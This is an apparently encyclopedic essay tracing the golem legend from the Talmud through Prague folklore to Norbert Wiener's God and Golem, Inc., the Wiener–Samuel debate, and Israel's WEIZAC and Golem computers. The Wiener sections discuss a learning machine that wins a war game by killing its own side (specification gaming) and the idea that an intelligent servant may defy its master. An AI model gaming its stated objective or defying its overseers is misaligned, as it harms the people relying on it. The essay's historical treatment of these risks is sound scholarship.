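# The golem as a parable for computers and artificial intelligence

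## The golem legend before computers

In Jewish legend, a golem is a human figure of clay or earth brought to life by Hebrew letters or a name of God. In the best-known story, set in late sixteenth-century Prague, Rabbi Judah Loew ben Bezalel (died 1609), also known as the Maharal, shapes a strong, mute servant from river mud to protect the city's Jews. When he no longer needs it, or when it starts smashing things, he pulls a slip of paper from its mouth or rubs a letter off its forehead, and it turns back into clay. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, scholars, novelists, rabbis and campaigners have used this story to talk about computers and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

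Much of the golem legend is more recent than it seems. The historical Rabbi Loew was a philosopher and Talmud scholar, and no writer of his time connects him with a golem. The mute man is ancient, and the letters that bring him to life are medieval. The servant that grows too strong for its maker first appears in print in 1674, and the golem that fights persecutors dates from the end of the nineteenth century. Modern writers often combine these elements and cite the result as ancient wisdom.

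### The word and Rava's man

The word *golem* occurs once in the Hebrew Bible, at Psalm 139:16, where the psalmist tells God, "Your eyes saw my unformed limbs." The last two words translate a form of *golem*, which other translators, as Gelbin (2021) notes in *The Golem*, render as "shapeless mass" or "embryo". The rabbis of the Talmud, the compilation of Jewish law and lore from late antiquity, applied the word to Adam. In tractate Sanhedrin (38b), Rabbi Yohanan bar Hanina describes the day of Adam's creation hour by hour. God gathers the dust in the first hour, makes it a golem in the second, stretches out the limbs in the third and casts in a soul in the fourth, so a golem in this sense is a person who does not yet have a soul.

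A second, less flattering sense of the word comes from the Mishnah, the older law code on which the Talmud comments. Avot 5:7 lists seven habits of the wise, such as not interrupting, not rushing to answer, and admitting when they have not heard something. The golem does the opposite. *Mishnayos Avos Perek 5 Mishnah 7* translates the word as "clod". The Jewish Press (2025) points out that the Mishnah elsewhere uses the same root for metal vessels that the smith has not finished, so the clod is an unfinished person. Golem still means "blockhead" in Yiddish and "dolt" in everyday modern Hebrew.

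The first artificial man in the tradition appears in Sanhedrin 65b. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, claims that the righteous could create a world if they wished, since only sin separates them from God. He then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no answer. In the translation printed in the Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Zeira concludes, "You were created by one of our colleagues. Return to your dust!" Two other rabbis, Hanina and Oshaya, study a "Book of Creation" every Sabbath eve and each time create a calf, which they eat.

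*The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, in The New Atlantis, counts twenty-three words in the Aramaic and notes that *golem* is not one of them. (The English text on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, says Rava created "a man, a golem", but the translator added the last two words to explain the first two.) The passage doesn't explain why Rava made the man or why Zeira unmakes him, and nobody blames Rava. The man does no work and disobeys no one. Later legend took from the passage the man's silence, which is how Zeira recognises him as artificial, and his return to dust at a word.

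### Medieval rituals

Medieval readers of *Sefer Yetzirah*, the "Book of Creation", asked how Rava had done it. This short early Hebrew text describes how God made the world from letters and numbers. God combines each of the twenty-two letters of the alphabet with every other, producing 231 pairs (22 × 21 ÷ 2), the "gates" through which all created things come into being. On this view, a person who mastered the combinations might repeat a small part of creation.

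Eleazar of Worms, a German mystic who died in 1238, left instructions for making a golem. Two people study the book together for three years, then knead fresh mountain soil in running water and form a human figure. They walk rapidly around it and recite the 231 pairs with the vowels and with names of God, each pair governing one part of the body. The order of recitation determines whether the golem is male or female. Abraham Abulafia, a Spanish mystic of the same century, warned that whoever mispronounces the letter of a limb may injure that limb in his own body. These early texts already described a danger, but it came from mistakes in the procedure rather than from the golem, and it fell on the person performing the ritual.

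Gershom Scholem, the twentieth-century historian of Jewish mysticism, held that the mystics were seeking an experience. The Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* quotes his view that the golem dissolved as soon as they had made it, and that its purpose was "purely psychic": forming the figure let the mystic contemplate God's creative power. The Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem* similarly describes rites in which the procedure mattered more than any use for the golem.

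Some of the medieval wording is hard to reconcile with this. Judah bar Barzillai, who wrote a commentary on *Sefer Yetzirah* in the late eleventh century, promised that two scholars who studied it for three years could make everything their hearts desired, and Eleazar himself wrote of righteous people who "created a man" with it. Perhaps this meant a man who stood up, but none of these texts describes him working. The New Atlantis, drawing on Moshe Idel's standard history of the subject, describes the medieval discussions as brief, obscure and few.

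Two details from this period passed into the later legend. One was the golem's muteness, which Naftali Zvi Herz explained in a prayer-book commentary of 1560 by saying that a man can make a creature by means of *Sefer Yetzirah* but only God can give it speech. The other was the writing on the golem's forehead. In a Hebrew text from around 1200, the prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man whose forehead bears a phrase ending in *emet*, "truth", and the man himself scratches out the first letter, leaving *met*, "dead". In later versions, the maker erases the letter to stop the golem.

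### Elijah of Chelm

The golem first appears as a servant, and as one that might become dangerous, in seventeenth-century versions of the legend. Its maker in these versions is Elijah of Chelm, a Polish rabbi who certainly existed. As Leiman notes in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?* (2007), Elijah joined a group of distinguished rabbis in 1564 in a ruling that allowed a woman to remarry. People knew him as a *ba'al shem*, a master of the divine name.

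The earliest full account is by a Christian, the German poet Christoph Arnold, in a letter that the scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil printed in 1674. Gelbin treats it as the template for the modern story. According to Arnold, Polish Jews make a silent man of clay to help with the housework and bring it to life with an amulet bearing the word *emet*. The golem is very small at first, but it grows a little every day until it is stronger than anyone in the house, and its frightened owners then remove the first letter to stop it. Elijah waited so long that his golem grew too tall for him to reach the amulet easily, and when he tried to lay it to rest, it fell on him and crushed him.

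The fairy-tale collector Jakob Grimm retold the story in a German journal in 1808 without naming Elijah. In his version, the master orders the golem to take off his boots so that it will bend down and he can reach its forehead. The golem obeys and the master removes the letter, but the clay falls and buries him. Grimm does not suggest that the golem meant any harm, since it only followed an order from a master who had misjudged the weight of the clay.

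Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century rabbi in Altona near Hamburg and a descendant of Elijah, got a milder version from his father. In it, Elijah sees the golem growing larger and larger and fears that it will destroy the universe. He pulls the holy name out of its forehead and it crumbles, but it injures him as he does so, leaving a scar on his face.

| | Arnold's letter (1674) | Emden (eighteenth century) |
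|---|---|---|
| How the author knew it | Report about Polish Jews by a Christian | Family tradition, from his father |
| What animates the golem | Amulet with *emet* | Holy name on the forehead |
| What goes wrong | It outgrows its makers | It outgrows its maker |
| What the maker fears | Its strength | The end of the universe |
| What happens to him | It crushes him | It scars his face |

It is unclear which version is older. Arnold's appeared in print several decades earlier, but he was an outsider who had the story second hand, at a time when Christian writers were presenting golem-making as Jewish sorcery. Gelbin cites a convert, Samuel Brenz, who reportedly did so in the early 1600s. Emden had reason to portray the maker kindly because he was descended from him. Both versions include the golem's growth and the maker's injury, so these features probably belonged to the tale as people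 told it in the seventeenth century, but the maker's death is less certain.

### How the story moved to Prague

Leiman's *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* (2004) reports no Hebrew book from the sixteenth, seventeenth or eighteenth century, in Prague or elsewhere, that connects Rabbi Loew with a golem. Loew wrote a great deal but never claimed to have made one, and neither his epitaph nor the chronicle of his contemporary David Gans mentions one. The strongest evidence is a list of famous golems by Yedidiah Weil (1721–1805), a scholar and native of Prague who wanted to show that golems had existed almost until his own day. The list includes Elijah's golem but not Loew's.

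The earliest known printed version of the story is a long footnote about the Altneuschul, Prague's oldest synagogue, in *Der jüdische Gil Blas*, a comic novel about a Jewish student that Joseph Seligmann Kohn published anonymously in 1834. On the Main Line's *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011) summarises the note, which says that the remains of Rabbi Loew's golem lie in the synagogue attic. The golem had been kept alive by a paper in its mouth bearing God's name, and the rabbi had one paper for weekdays and another for the Sabbath. One Friday evening he forgot to take the paper out. As the congregation sang Psalm 92, which begins the Sabbath, the golem went wild and the building swayed. The rabbi stopped the prayer and put in the weekday paper, the golem calmed down, and the service went on.

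A reader of the blog objected that the note might belong to a later edition, because a review from September 1834 mentions another Loew legend from the book but not the golem. This is weak evidence, since a reviewer can easily pass over a line in a footnote, and specialists have since accepted the date. *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (Dekel and Gurley, 2025) traces three of the best-known legends about Loew, including the golem, to Kohn's novel. Dekel and Gurley had earlier found the Prague golem in a Viennese magazine from 1836, as they recall in *The Accidental Golem Hunters* (2017). Before these finds, Leiman had dated the legend's first appearance in print to 1837. He also thought that the early accounts rested on oral tradition, perhaps from the later eighteenth century. He may be right about that, though Weil's list is evidence against a much older tradition.

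By 1847 the story had its familiar shape. Leopold Weisel, a Bohemian Jewish physician who collected folktales, describes a servant that chops wood, carries water and sweeps the streets, needs no food or wages, and never answers back. Each Friday the rabbi takes the *shem*, the paper with the divine name, out of its mouth so that it can rest. One week he forgets, and the golem tears down houses and uproots trees. Jewish law forbids both making and destroying on the Sabbath, but the whole community follows the service at the Altneuschul, which has not yet begun its prayers, so the rabbi can still act. He runs to the golem and rips out the paper, and the clay falls to pieces. After that he makes no more golems. In this version the golem runs wild because its master skipped a routine step, not because it has grown or misread an order.

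Redfield's *Cooking the Books* (2011) cites Idel's suggestion that storytellers may have transferred Elijah's golem to Loew because he was more famous. The Prague setting also helped, since Emperor Rudolf II, a patron of science and the occult, held his court there. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, however, the Chelm story was as popular as the Prague one for much of the nineteenth century and fell behind only around 1900.

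### Rosenberg's book of 1909

The golem's role as protector of the Jews was the last to develop. It appears in a satirical story by the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz, which the Jewish Museum Berlin dates to 1890 and the Jewish Review of Books to 1893. In the story, the golem beats back the ghetto's attackers so thoroughly that the Jews beg the rabbi to stop it, because soon there will be no gentiles left to heat their ovens on the Sabbath. The National Endowment for the Humanities, in *golem revival*, describes every earlier Prague golem as only a domestic servant and dates the change to 1909, which is slightly too late.

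The 1909 book did far more to spread the idea. Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi who later emigrated to Canada, published it, and it is usually known in English as *The Wondrous Deeds of the Maharal*. Rosenberg presented it as an eyewitness account by Loew's son-in-law, Isaac Katz, from a manuscript in the "Royal Library in Metz". In the story, Prague's Jews suffer repeatedly under the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murder Christians for their blood. Loew disputes the charge with a cardinal named Johann Sylvester, wins over Rudolf II, and in 1580 makes a golem as a further safeguard. The golem, called Yosele, helps him foil plots for ten years, after which he unmakes it.

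There was no such library. When Leiman asked a head librarian in Metz about it, he got a disdainful look. No Cardinal Johann Sylvester served in Prague, and the book has Loew meeting the emperor Rudolf in 1573, when the emperor was Maximilian II. Rosenberg's 1913 sequel, supposedly from the same library, takes its plot and even its characters' names from a short story by Arthur Conan Doyle. Leiman nonetheless defends Rosenberg. A biography that Rosenberg wrote or helped to write for his seventieth birthday celebration lists the golem book under folk literature, apart from his rabbinical works, and there is no record of him claiming it was history.

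Rosenberg's readers often took his account for history, and another rabbi, Chaim Bloch, spread it further with a plagiarised reworking in German. Some people now believe that the tale of the golem defending the ghetto comes from Loew's own century. Others overcorrect and trace even the link between Loew and the golem to Rosenberg, as Tikvah (2022), a Jewish educational organisation, did, although that link already appears in Kohn's footnote, written seventy-five years earlier.

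Rosenberg's golem is also much tamer than its reputation suggests. The Seforim Blog's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* (2010) points out that it never kills anyone, Christian or Jew. The New Atlantis describes it as reasonable "in a literal-minded way", with no more than a hint of escaping control, but Redfield, who worked from a Yiddish version, describes a malfunction at the end. The popular image of a rampaging giant owes more to the Grimm and Weisel tradition and to Paul Wegener's 1920 silent film, *The Golem: How He Came into the World*.

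The flood episode is harder to date. The rabbi's wife sends the golem for water, and it keeps fetching more until the house is awash. Weisel's golem carries water without any accident, and the flood seems to first appear in Rosenberg's version. It closely resembles Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), in which an apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Jewish authors of the 1840s proposed that Goethe had taken his idea from the golem, and scholars still argue over who borrowed from whom, a dispute that extends to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. For the flood, at least, the dates favour Goethe as the source, since his poem is more than a century older than the flooding golem. Weisel had already compared the rabbi's trouble to the apprentice's in 1847. Gelbin calls the poem an obvious model for later additions to the legend, but nobody has shown whether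 Rosenberg had it in mind.

| Motif | Earliest known source | Form it takes there |
|---|---|---|
| Muteness | Talmud, Sanhedrin 65b | Rava's man cannot answer Rabbi Zeira |
| Erased letter | Hebrew text on Jeremiah, around 1200 | The creature erases the letter itself |
| Household service | Arnold's letter, 1674 | Polish Jews use golems for housework |
| Growth | Arnold's letter, 1674 | It grows daily and finally crushes its maker |
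| Rabbi Loew as maker | Kohn's novel, 1834 | A footnote on the Altneuschul |
| Forgotten Sabbath | Kohn's novel, 1834 | The golem rages until the rabbi changes the paper |
| Defence of the community | Peretz's story, 1890 or 1893 | It fights off attackers; the blood libel enters with Rosenberg in 1909 |
| Flood of carried water | Apparently Rosenberg, 1909 | Probably after Goethe's broom of 1797 |

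### From golem to robot

The first famous link between the golem and modern machinery came from another citizen of Prague, Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Its robots are artificial workers, mass-produced for slave labour, who revolt and kill their masters. In a 1935 interview Čapek called the play his own modern rendering of the golem legend and added that "the Robot is the Golem made flesh by mass production". Gelbin and the compiler of a Sefaria anthology both take the sentence from a 1995 essay by Norma Contrada, so it reaches English readers at second hand. Because Čapek was looking back over fifteen years, the remark is somewhat better evidence of how he had come to see his robots than of where he got them. Mass production is a real departure from the legend, in which golems are made one at a time by one or two people who have usually had to study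 for it. The owner of a robot factory needs no such learning.

Readers need three terms from current AI research to follow later writers' comparisons. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A *large language model* is an AI system trained on a large amount of text to produce text of its own. Current chatbots use these models. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks with many steps, often with a large language model choosing each step.

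## Norbert Wiener's God and Golem, Inc. (1964)

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. During the Second World War he worked on fire control, the aiming of guns at moving targets, according to the biographical note in his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. His central idea was feedback, in which a system compares its present state with its goal and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The psychologist Steven Pinker credits him with using this idea to explain purposes and goals, which had seemed mysterious until then. For the last fifteen years of his life, Wiener worried that engineers who could build goals into machines might build in the wrong ones.

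*God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) discusses three points at which Wiener thought cybernetics touched religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce, and the joint work of people and machines. The book is under a hundred pages and grew out of lectures at Yale and a seminar at Royaumont, near Paris, in 1962. Wiener died shortly before it came out. Early in the book, Wiener sets aside the idea of an all-powerful God because he thinks words like "omnipotence" express reverence for very great power and lead to paradoxes if taken literally. This leaves him with a creator of limited power, whom he can compare with an engineer.

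### Machines that learn

Wiener considers systems that turn incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some rule. By his definition, such a system learns if it adjusts its rule to score better on a criterion of merit for the results. The definition doesn't mention consciousness.

His main example is a program for playing checkers (draughts) written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. As Wiener describes it, the program gives each legal move a figure of merit, which can be a simple weighted sum:

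merit = *a* × command of squares + *b* × mobility + *c* × number of pieces

It then plays the move with the highest figure. If the weights *a*, *b* and *c* never change, the program has a rigid playing style, and a trick that beats it once will beat it every time. So between games the program goes back over the games it has played and evaluates the weights, favouring those associated with winning.

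Wiener gives 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as two possible sets of weights for command, mobility and pieces. If one move gains a unit of command, and another gains a unit of mobility and two of pieces, the moves score 9 and 12 under 9:4:4, so the program plays the second. Under 10:3:2 they score 10 and 7, so it plays the first, even though no one has given it a new instruction for that position.

After a day or so of this, the program could beat Samuel fairly consistently. Samuel was no expert at checkers, and with a little more instruction he could win again. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* says the program played at championship level, but Wiener rated it lower. He thought it played a reasonably good game and was weak at finishing off an opponent.

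Wiener sees a religious question in the program's victory over its maker. In the Book of Job and Milton's *Paradise Lost*, he says, the Devil plays a game against God for human souls. Orthodox Jews and Christians hold that God created the Devil, so God is playing against his own creature. If God is omnipotent, the game is a sham that only a fool would enter, but if the game is real, God might lose and is therefore not omnipotent. Wiener asks whether any creator can play a significant game with something he has made, even a limited creator like Samuel, who for a while lost to his own program.

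Wiener accepts that, in a sense, Samuel put all the program's skill there himself, but he denies that Samuel foresaw every habit it would pick up, since otherwise he would have beaten it easily. That doesn't quite follow, because a designer could know exactly how a program chooses its moves and still lose to it if he can't do the arithmetic fast enough. The difference matters little to the player, who can't predict the next move in either case. Wiener doesn't mention Elijah of Chelm's golem, which grew too big for its maker to manage, though it would have suited this chapter well.

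Learning of this kind depends on a clear criterion of success. In checkers, it may be very unclear how to win, but the players can always tell who has won. Wiener contrasts this with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules, so winning means nothing and no player could learn a successful strategy. Much of the rest of the book concerns activities that fall between the two.

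### Machines that reproduce

In the chapters on reproduction, the most technical in the book, Wiener distinguishes a pictorial image, which looks like the original, from an operative image, which does what the original does. Pygmalion's statue was a pictorial image of his ideal woman and became an operative one when the gods brought it to life. Wiener defines a machine as a device that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones. Any other device that gives the same output for every input is therefore an operative image of it, whatever it looks like.

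To make such a copy, he starts with a "black box", a machine whose inner workings nobody can see, and a set of "white boxes", simple circuits of known design. He chooses white boxes *W*₁, *W*₂, *W*₃ and so on that can approximate any machine when combined in the right amounts:

black box ≈ *c*₁*W*₁ + *c*₂*W*₂ + *c*₃*W*₃ + …

To find the amount *c*₁, an engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and *W*₁, multiplies their outputs together and averages the product over time. This average gives the right amount because Wiener has chosen white boxes whose outputs are uncorrelated with one another and have unit strength. Noise makes a good test signal because, given long enough, it will come close to any message the machine could receive. If the averages directly set the dials that control the white boxes, another machine acquires the black box's behaviour without human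 involvement. Copying errors provide variation, and later copies inherit them, so Wiener's scheme also has the ingredients of Darwinian evolution.

Philosophers and biochemists told Wiener that his account of machine reproduction had nothing to do with life, which copies itself molecule by molecule from a template. Wiener agreed that the details differ, and claimed only that there is at least one way for a machine to reproduce. He also compared the adjustable white boxes to the nutrients from which a gene builds its copy. But human engineers have to build the white boxes first, so his machines copy their own behaviour but not their physical structure.

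In this scheme a message can create a machine, which is closer to the letter combinations of *Sefer Yetzirah* than anything else in the book, though Wiener doesn't make the comparison. The publisher's description in Penguin Random House's *God & Golem, Inc* (1966) mentions the golem at this point, in the question of whether God is to golem as man is to machines. That would make humanity the golem, as in the Talmud's account of Adam, whereas in Wiener's own text the golem is the machine.

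### The gadget worshiper

The fifth chapter is about why people want such machines and what may happen when they get them. Wiener starts with sorcery. Two hundred years ago, he writes, the Inquisition would have condemned a scholar who claimed to make machines that learn or reproduce, unless the scholar had first won over a great patron. His example is Rabbi Loew, who "claimed that his incantations blew breath of life into the Golem of clay" and persuaded the emperor Rudolf. Wiener repeats this nineteenth-century legend as history, but his point is about patronage. He jokes that a modern inventor could cast black spells in perfect safety as long as a computing-machine company found them useful, which fits the "Inc." in the title.

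Wiener uses the Black Mass to explain why sorcery is a sin. The sorcerer and the orthodox Christian agree that the consecrated bread has real power, and the sorcerer sins by using this power for himself. Automation seems almost as miraculous to ordinary people. Wiener sees nothing wrong with being curious about it, but he thinks that using it purely for personal profit or to start a nuclear war is morally equivalent to sorcery.

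The person most likely to commit this sin is the "gadget worshiper", an engineer or manager who admires machines because he is impatient with people. Wiener says he knows the capitalist variety best but that communist countries have them too. The gadget worshiper chooses meek subordinates, who are then useless whenever he isn't directing them. A machine suits him much better because it is fast and dependable, never talks back and needs no personal consideration. Wiener mentions the robots of Čapek's *R.U.R.* and the slave of Aladdin's lamp, who doesn't even need a room. Such a servant will never question its master's purposes, however bad they are. Weisel's golem of 1847, which worked without wages and never answered back, fits the description almost exactly, though Wiener again doesn't use it.

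The gadget worshiper also wants something to blame. Wiener admits that this motive is hard to establish in any particular case, but he thinks it plays a considerable role. He sees the same motive when shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat, when firing squads get some blank cartridges among the live ones, and when Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official Israel tried in 1961, pleaded that he had followed orders. Wiener expects that whoever pushes the button in the next atomic war will ease his conscience in the same way. A machine is especially convenient for this because people credit it with objectivity and can't fully understand it. Even a machine that works perfectly can let its owner avoid responsibility for what he has decided to do.

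### Literal-minded magic

Sorcery is also dangerous to the sorcerer, and here Wiener turns to three stories, none of which involves a golem.

| Story | What the person wants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "The Fisherman and the Jinni", from the *Thousand and One Nights* | Nothing in particular; he opens a sealed jar | The jinni has vowed to kill whoever frees it, and the fisherman tricks it back into the jar |
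| Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" | A broom to fetch water for him | He has forgotten the words that stop it, and nearly drowns before his master returns |
| W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" | £200 | His son dies in a factory accident, and the company pays the parents £200 |

Wiener concludes that magic is "singularly literal-minded": if it grants anything, it grants what you asked for, whether or not you meant it. Only "The Monkey's Paw" really shows this. The father assumed his son would live, so he never made that a condition. In Goethe's poem, the broom does what the boy told it to do, but the trouble is that he can't stop it. The jinni isn't literal-minded, since it grants no wish and wants to kill the fisherman. A holy man enchanted the paw to teach people not to defy fate, so even the paw isn't neutral. The authors of such stories make the wishes go wrong, so the stories can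 illustrate a danger from machines without being evidence for it.

Wiener makes a separate argument about machines, based on his definition of learning. A learning machine improves only on the criterion its makers gave it. This is harmless in checkers, where the criterion fully defines winning. But if generals train a machine on a war game with a conventional definition of victory that leaves out the survival of their own side, the machine may win by exterminating that side. Researchers now use the term "specification gaming" for a related problem in AI systems.

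War is an especially bad case because nobody knows how to write the definition. No one had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so the machine would have to learn from a game. Armies have always based their games on the last war. Wiener suspected that the United States and Russia were toying with the idea of letting learning machines decide when to launch. He offered no evidence, saying only that he knew of nothing to contradict it.

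People often state their wishes badly without serious harm, because they see the results as they come in and can turn back. Wiener thinks the risk of catastrophe is much greater when the feedback is inside a machine that no one can inspect until it has finished. He says he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless there was a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree. He also puts little trust in "failsafe" devices. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down, but only because he already knows that it might explode.

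Wiener does not use the golem to make this point, so anyone who remembers a literal-minded golem in his book has combined its title with Jacobs's story. Apart from the title, he names the golem only in the remark about Rudolf and on the last page, where he calls the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague". He writes as if he had already made this comparison, though he hasn't, and then defends the title as within an author's normal liberty. Most golem stories would not have illustrated the problem of literal wishes well, since the Chelm golem grows too large and the Prague golem runs wild when its master forgets a routine. Grimm's version, in which the golem bends down as ordered and then falls on its master, comes closest.

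### People and machines together

Wiener's remedy was to keep a person involved throughout. Computers were faster and more accurate than people, but the brain could work with vague ideas that any computer of his day would have rejected as formless. He wanted people and computers each to do what they were good at.

He had worked on one such combination himself, an artificial hand for people who had lost their own at the wrist. Most of the muscles that move the fingers are in the forearm and remain after the amputation. Electrodes pick up their electrical signals, which control motors in the artificial hand. Pressure gauges in the fingertips can drive vibrators against the skin of the stump, which gives the wearer back a kind of touch and the feedback needed to use the hand well.

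Wiener used translation to show what to do when nobody can write down the criterion for success. He suggested a partial test in which one machine translates a text from English into Danish, another translates it back, and an English reader judges whether the result is recognisable. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a good translation. Since he saw no prospect of formal rules for good translation, he proposed that an expert translator correct the machine's exercises, as a schoolteacher would, or choose among several versions that it offered. He thought this was the best anyone could hope for from mechanical translation, which was far too pessimistic. But developers now use human judgment in a similar way when they train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, largely because it is hard to write formal rules for a good answer.

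Wiener recommended the same approach for medical diagnosis, where he expected that a machine working without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths. But the approach requires someone who can tell a good result from a bad one. Wiener ends the chapter by noting that there are no experts in atomic warfare, so his remedy would not work in the case that worried him most.

### The exchange with Samuel

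Wiener had been making parts of this argument since the 1940s. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an essay he wrote for the New York Times in 1949, two drafts of which the editor turned down. The essay already used "The Monkey's Paw" to warn that machines would do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. In a passage that Vice reproduces, Wiener also warns that every degree of independence we give a learning machine is a degree of possible defiance, and that we have no reason to expect such machines to be well disposed to us.

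Both warnings appear again in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a Science article adapted from a lecture he had given the previous December. Wiener attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. His evidence was Samuel's program, which after 10 to 20 hours of play could beat the man who had programmed it. He also argued that people may not understand what a machine is doing until it is too late to matter. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt under a mountain of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. An off switch won't help him if he lacks the information to know when to use it. Wiener compares him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't feel the position of his legs.

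Wiener presents the warning about defiance as a paradox about slavery. We want a slave to be intelligent enough to help us but also subservient, and complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience. A clever Greek slave must often have controlled his less intelligent Roman master. This danger differs from that of the bottle factory, which does exactly what its owner told it to do, but Wiener moves between the two without noting the difference.

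Samuel replied in Science that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in an extract printed in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, barring the odd malfunction, nothing comes out of it that hasn't been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules, and it can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

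Later learning systems have most clearly weakened Samuel's premise that a programmer must tell the machine how to proceed. This was a normal assumption at the time. Burck (1964) made the same point about classification in the Fortune article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, writing that people often can't say how they sort things into categories, yet a researcher has to specify a method for a machine to do it. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron at Cornell, an early machine that learned to classify from examples, already existed by then. People choose the design and training procedure of today's large language models, but the models' billions of numerical weights are set by training rather than by hand, and researchers can only partly interpret them.

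Samuel's claim that nothing comes out that hasn't gone in is still true in a way, since the output depends on the program, the data and perhaps some random numbers. But that is little comfort if the people who supply them can't predict the output. Wiener's argument depended only on this unpredictability, which Samuel's own program had already shown on a small scale.

The success of learning systems doesn't settle whether a machine can have a will. If Samuel is right that it can't, he has a good reply to the slave paradox, which seems to require a servant with wishes of its own. But this doesn't answer the argument about literal-mindedness, because the machine that wins the war game by killing its own side doesn't need a will to do so. The killing could even be one of Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", a step that follows from the goal the machine's makers specified.

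Samuel didn't change his mind. In comments drafted for the editor of Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. He conceded that computers would soon enter many fields that Wiener had thought closed to them. He also quoted with approval Wiener's 1952 statement that the danger from machines is not one of independent will but of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". That is very close to the argument about the monkey's paw, so the two men agreed more than Samuel's tone suggests. Samuel's remaining complaint was that people who followed Wiener blamed the computer for human failings. This is unfair to *God and Golem, Inc.*, in which Wiener blames the gadget worshiper. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener was asked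 whether computers might get the upper hand, and he answered that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness".

### Early readers

J. Michael Crichton, then a Harvard student and later the author of *Jurassic Park*, reviewed the book for the Harvard Crimson in 1964. *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine* called it "both fascinating and frustrating". Crichton complained that Wiener leapt from idea to idea like a mountain goat and that readers without advanced mathematics couldn't follow some of his points even in principle. He also noted that, despite the subtitle, Wiener treated religion only secondarily and was mainly concerned with the practical problems of living with machines. This seems right, and it helps explain why the golem appears so rarely in the book.

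The book won a National Book Award in 1965 in the category of science, philosophy and religion, according to The Marginalian (2019). It also influenced Frank Herbert's novel *Destination: Void* (1966), which borrows freely from Wiener's terminology, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Wiener, Norbert*.

Later readers have tended to focus on the parts of Wiener's work closest to their own interests. Jewish Philosophy Place's *Cybernetics (God and Golem)* (2012) reads the book as an attack on the taboo that separated machines from living systems. On LessWrong, an online forum long interested in AI risk, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* points out how much the 1960 article overlaps with the forum's own discussions. It quotes the passages on the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice, but Wiener's article doesn't mention the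 golem.

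## Golem Aleph and Gershom Scholem's speech at the Weizmann Institute (1965)

A year after Wiener's book, the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, Israel, dedicated a computer called Golem Aleph, or "Golem 1". Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, gave the opening speech and compared the golem with the computer point by point, mostly as a joke. Wiener had used the golem for little more than a title.

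### WEIZAC and the Golem machines

Chaim Pekeris (1908–1993), a Lithuanian-born mathematician trained in the United States, headed the institute's department of applied mathematics and wanted a computer for it from the start. In 1947 an advisory committee that included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann backed the idea. Pekeris later said that Einstein had hesitated because computers were still experimental and very expensive, but that von Neumann persuaded him. The computer von Neumann was then building at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton became the model for Israel's first, the WEIZAC (Weizmann Automatic Computer).

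Gerald Estrin, an engineer from the Princeton project, led the construction in Rehovot from June 1954. When his team connected the power in March 1955, a component blew up and threw sparks. The machine ran its first program in October 1955. That month a headline in the newspaper *Hatzofe* announced that the "electronic brain" had four times the memory of the one at Princeton (reproduced in the National Library of Israel's *WEIZAC and GOLEM*). The design did have room for 4,096 words (units of data) against Princeton's 1,024, but Corry and Leviathan (2019), in *WEIZAC*, found that the new memory went into operation only in September 1956. Until then the machine used a slower magnetic drum.

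Accounts of the cost differ. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* puts it at about $50,000, or a fifth of the institute's annual budget, whereas Corry and Leviathan put it at about $350,000, more than a third of the 1954 budget. The lower figure probably comes from Pekeris, who kept telling colleagues that Chaim Weizmann, the institute's founder, had set aside $50,000 for a computer. Corry and Leviathan found no record of this, but they did find a plan from the 1940s to divide $250,000 for equipment equally among five departments. Each department would have received $50,000, which may also explain the claim that the computer took a fifth of the annual budget.

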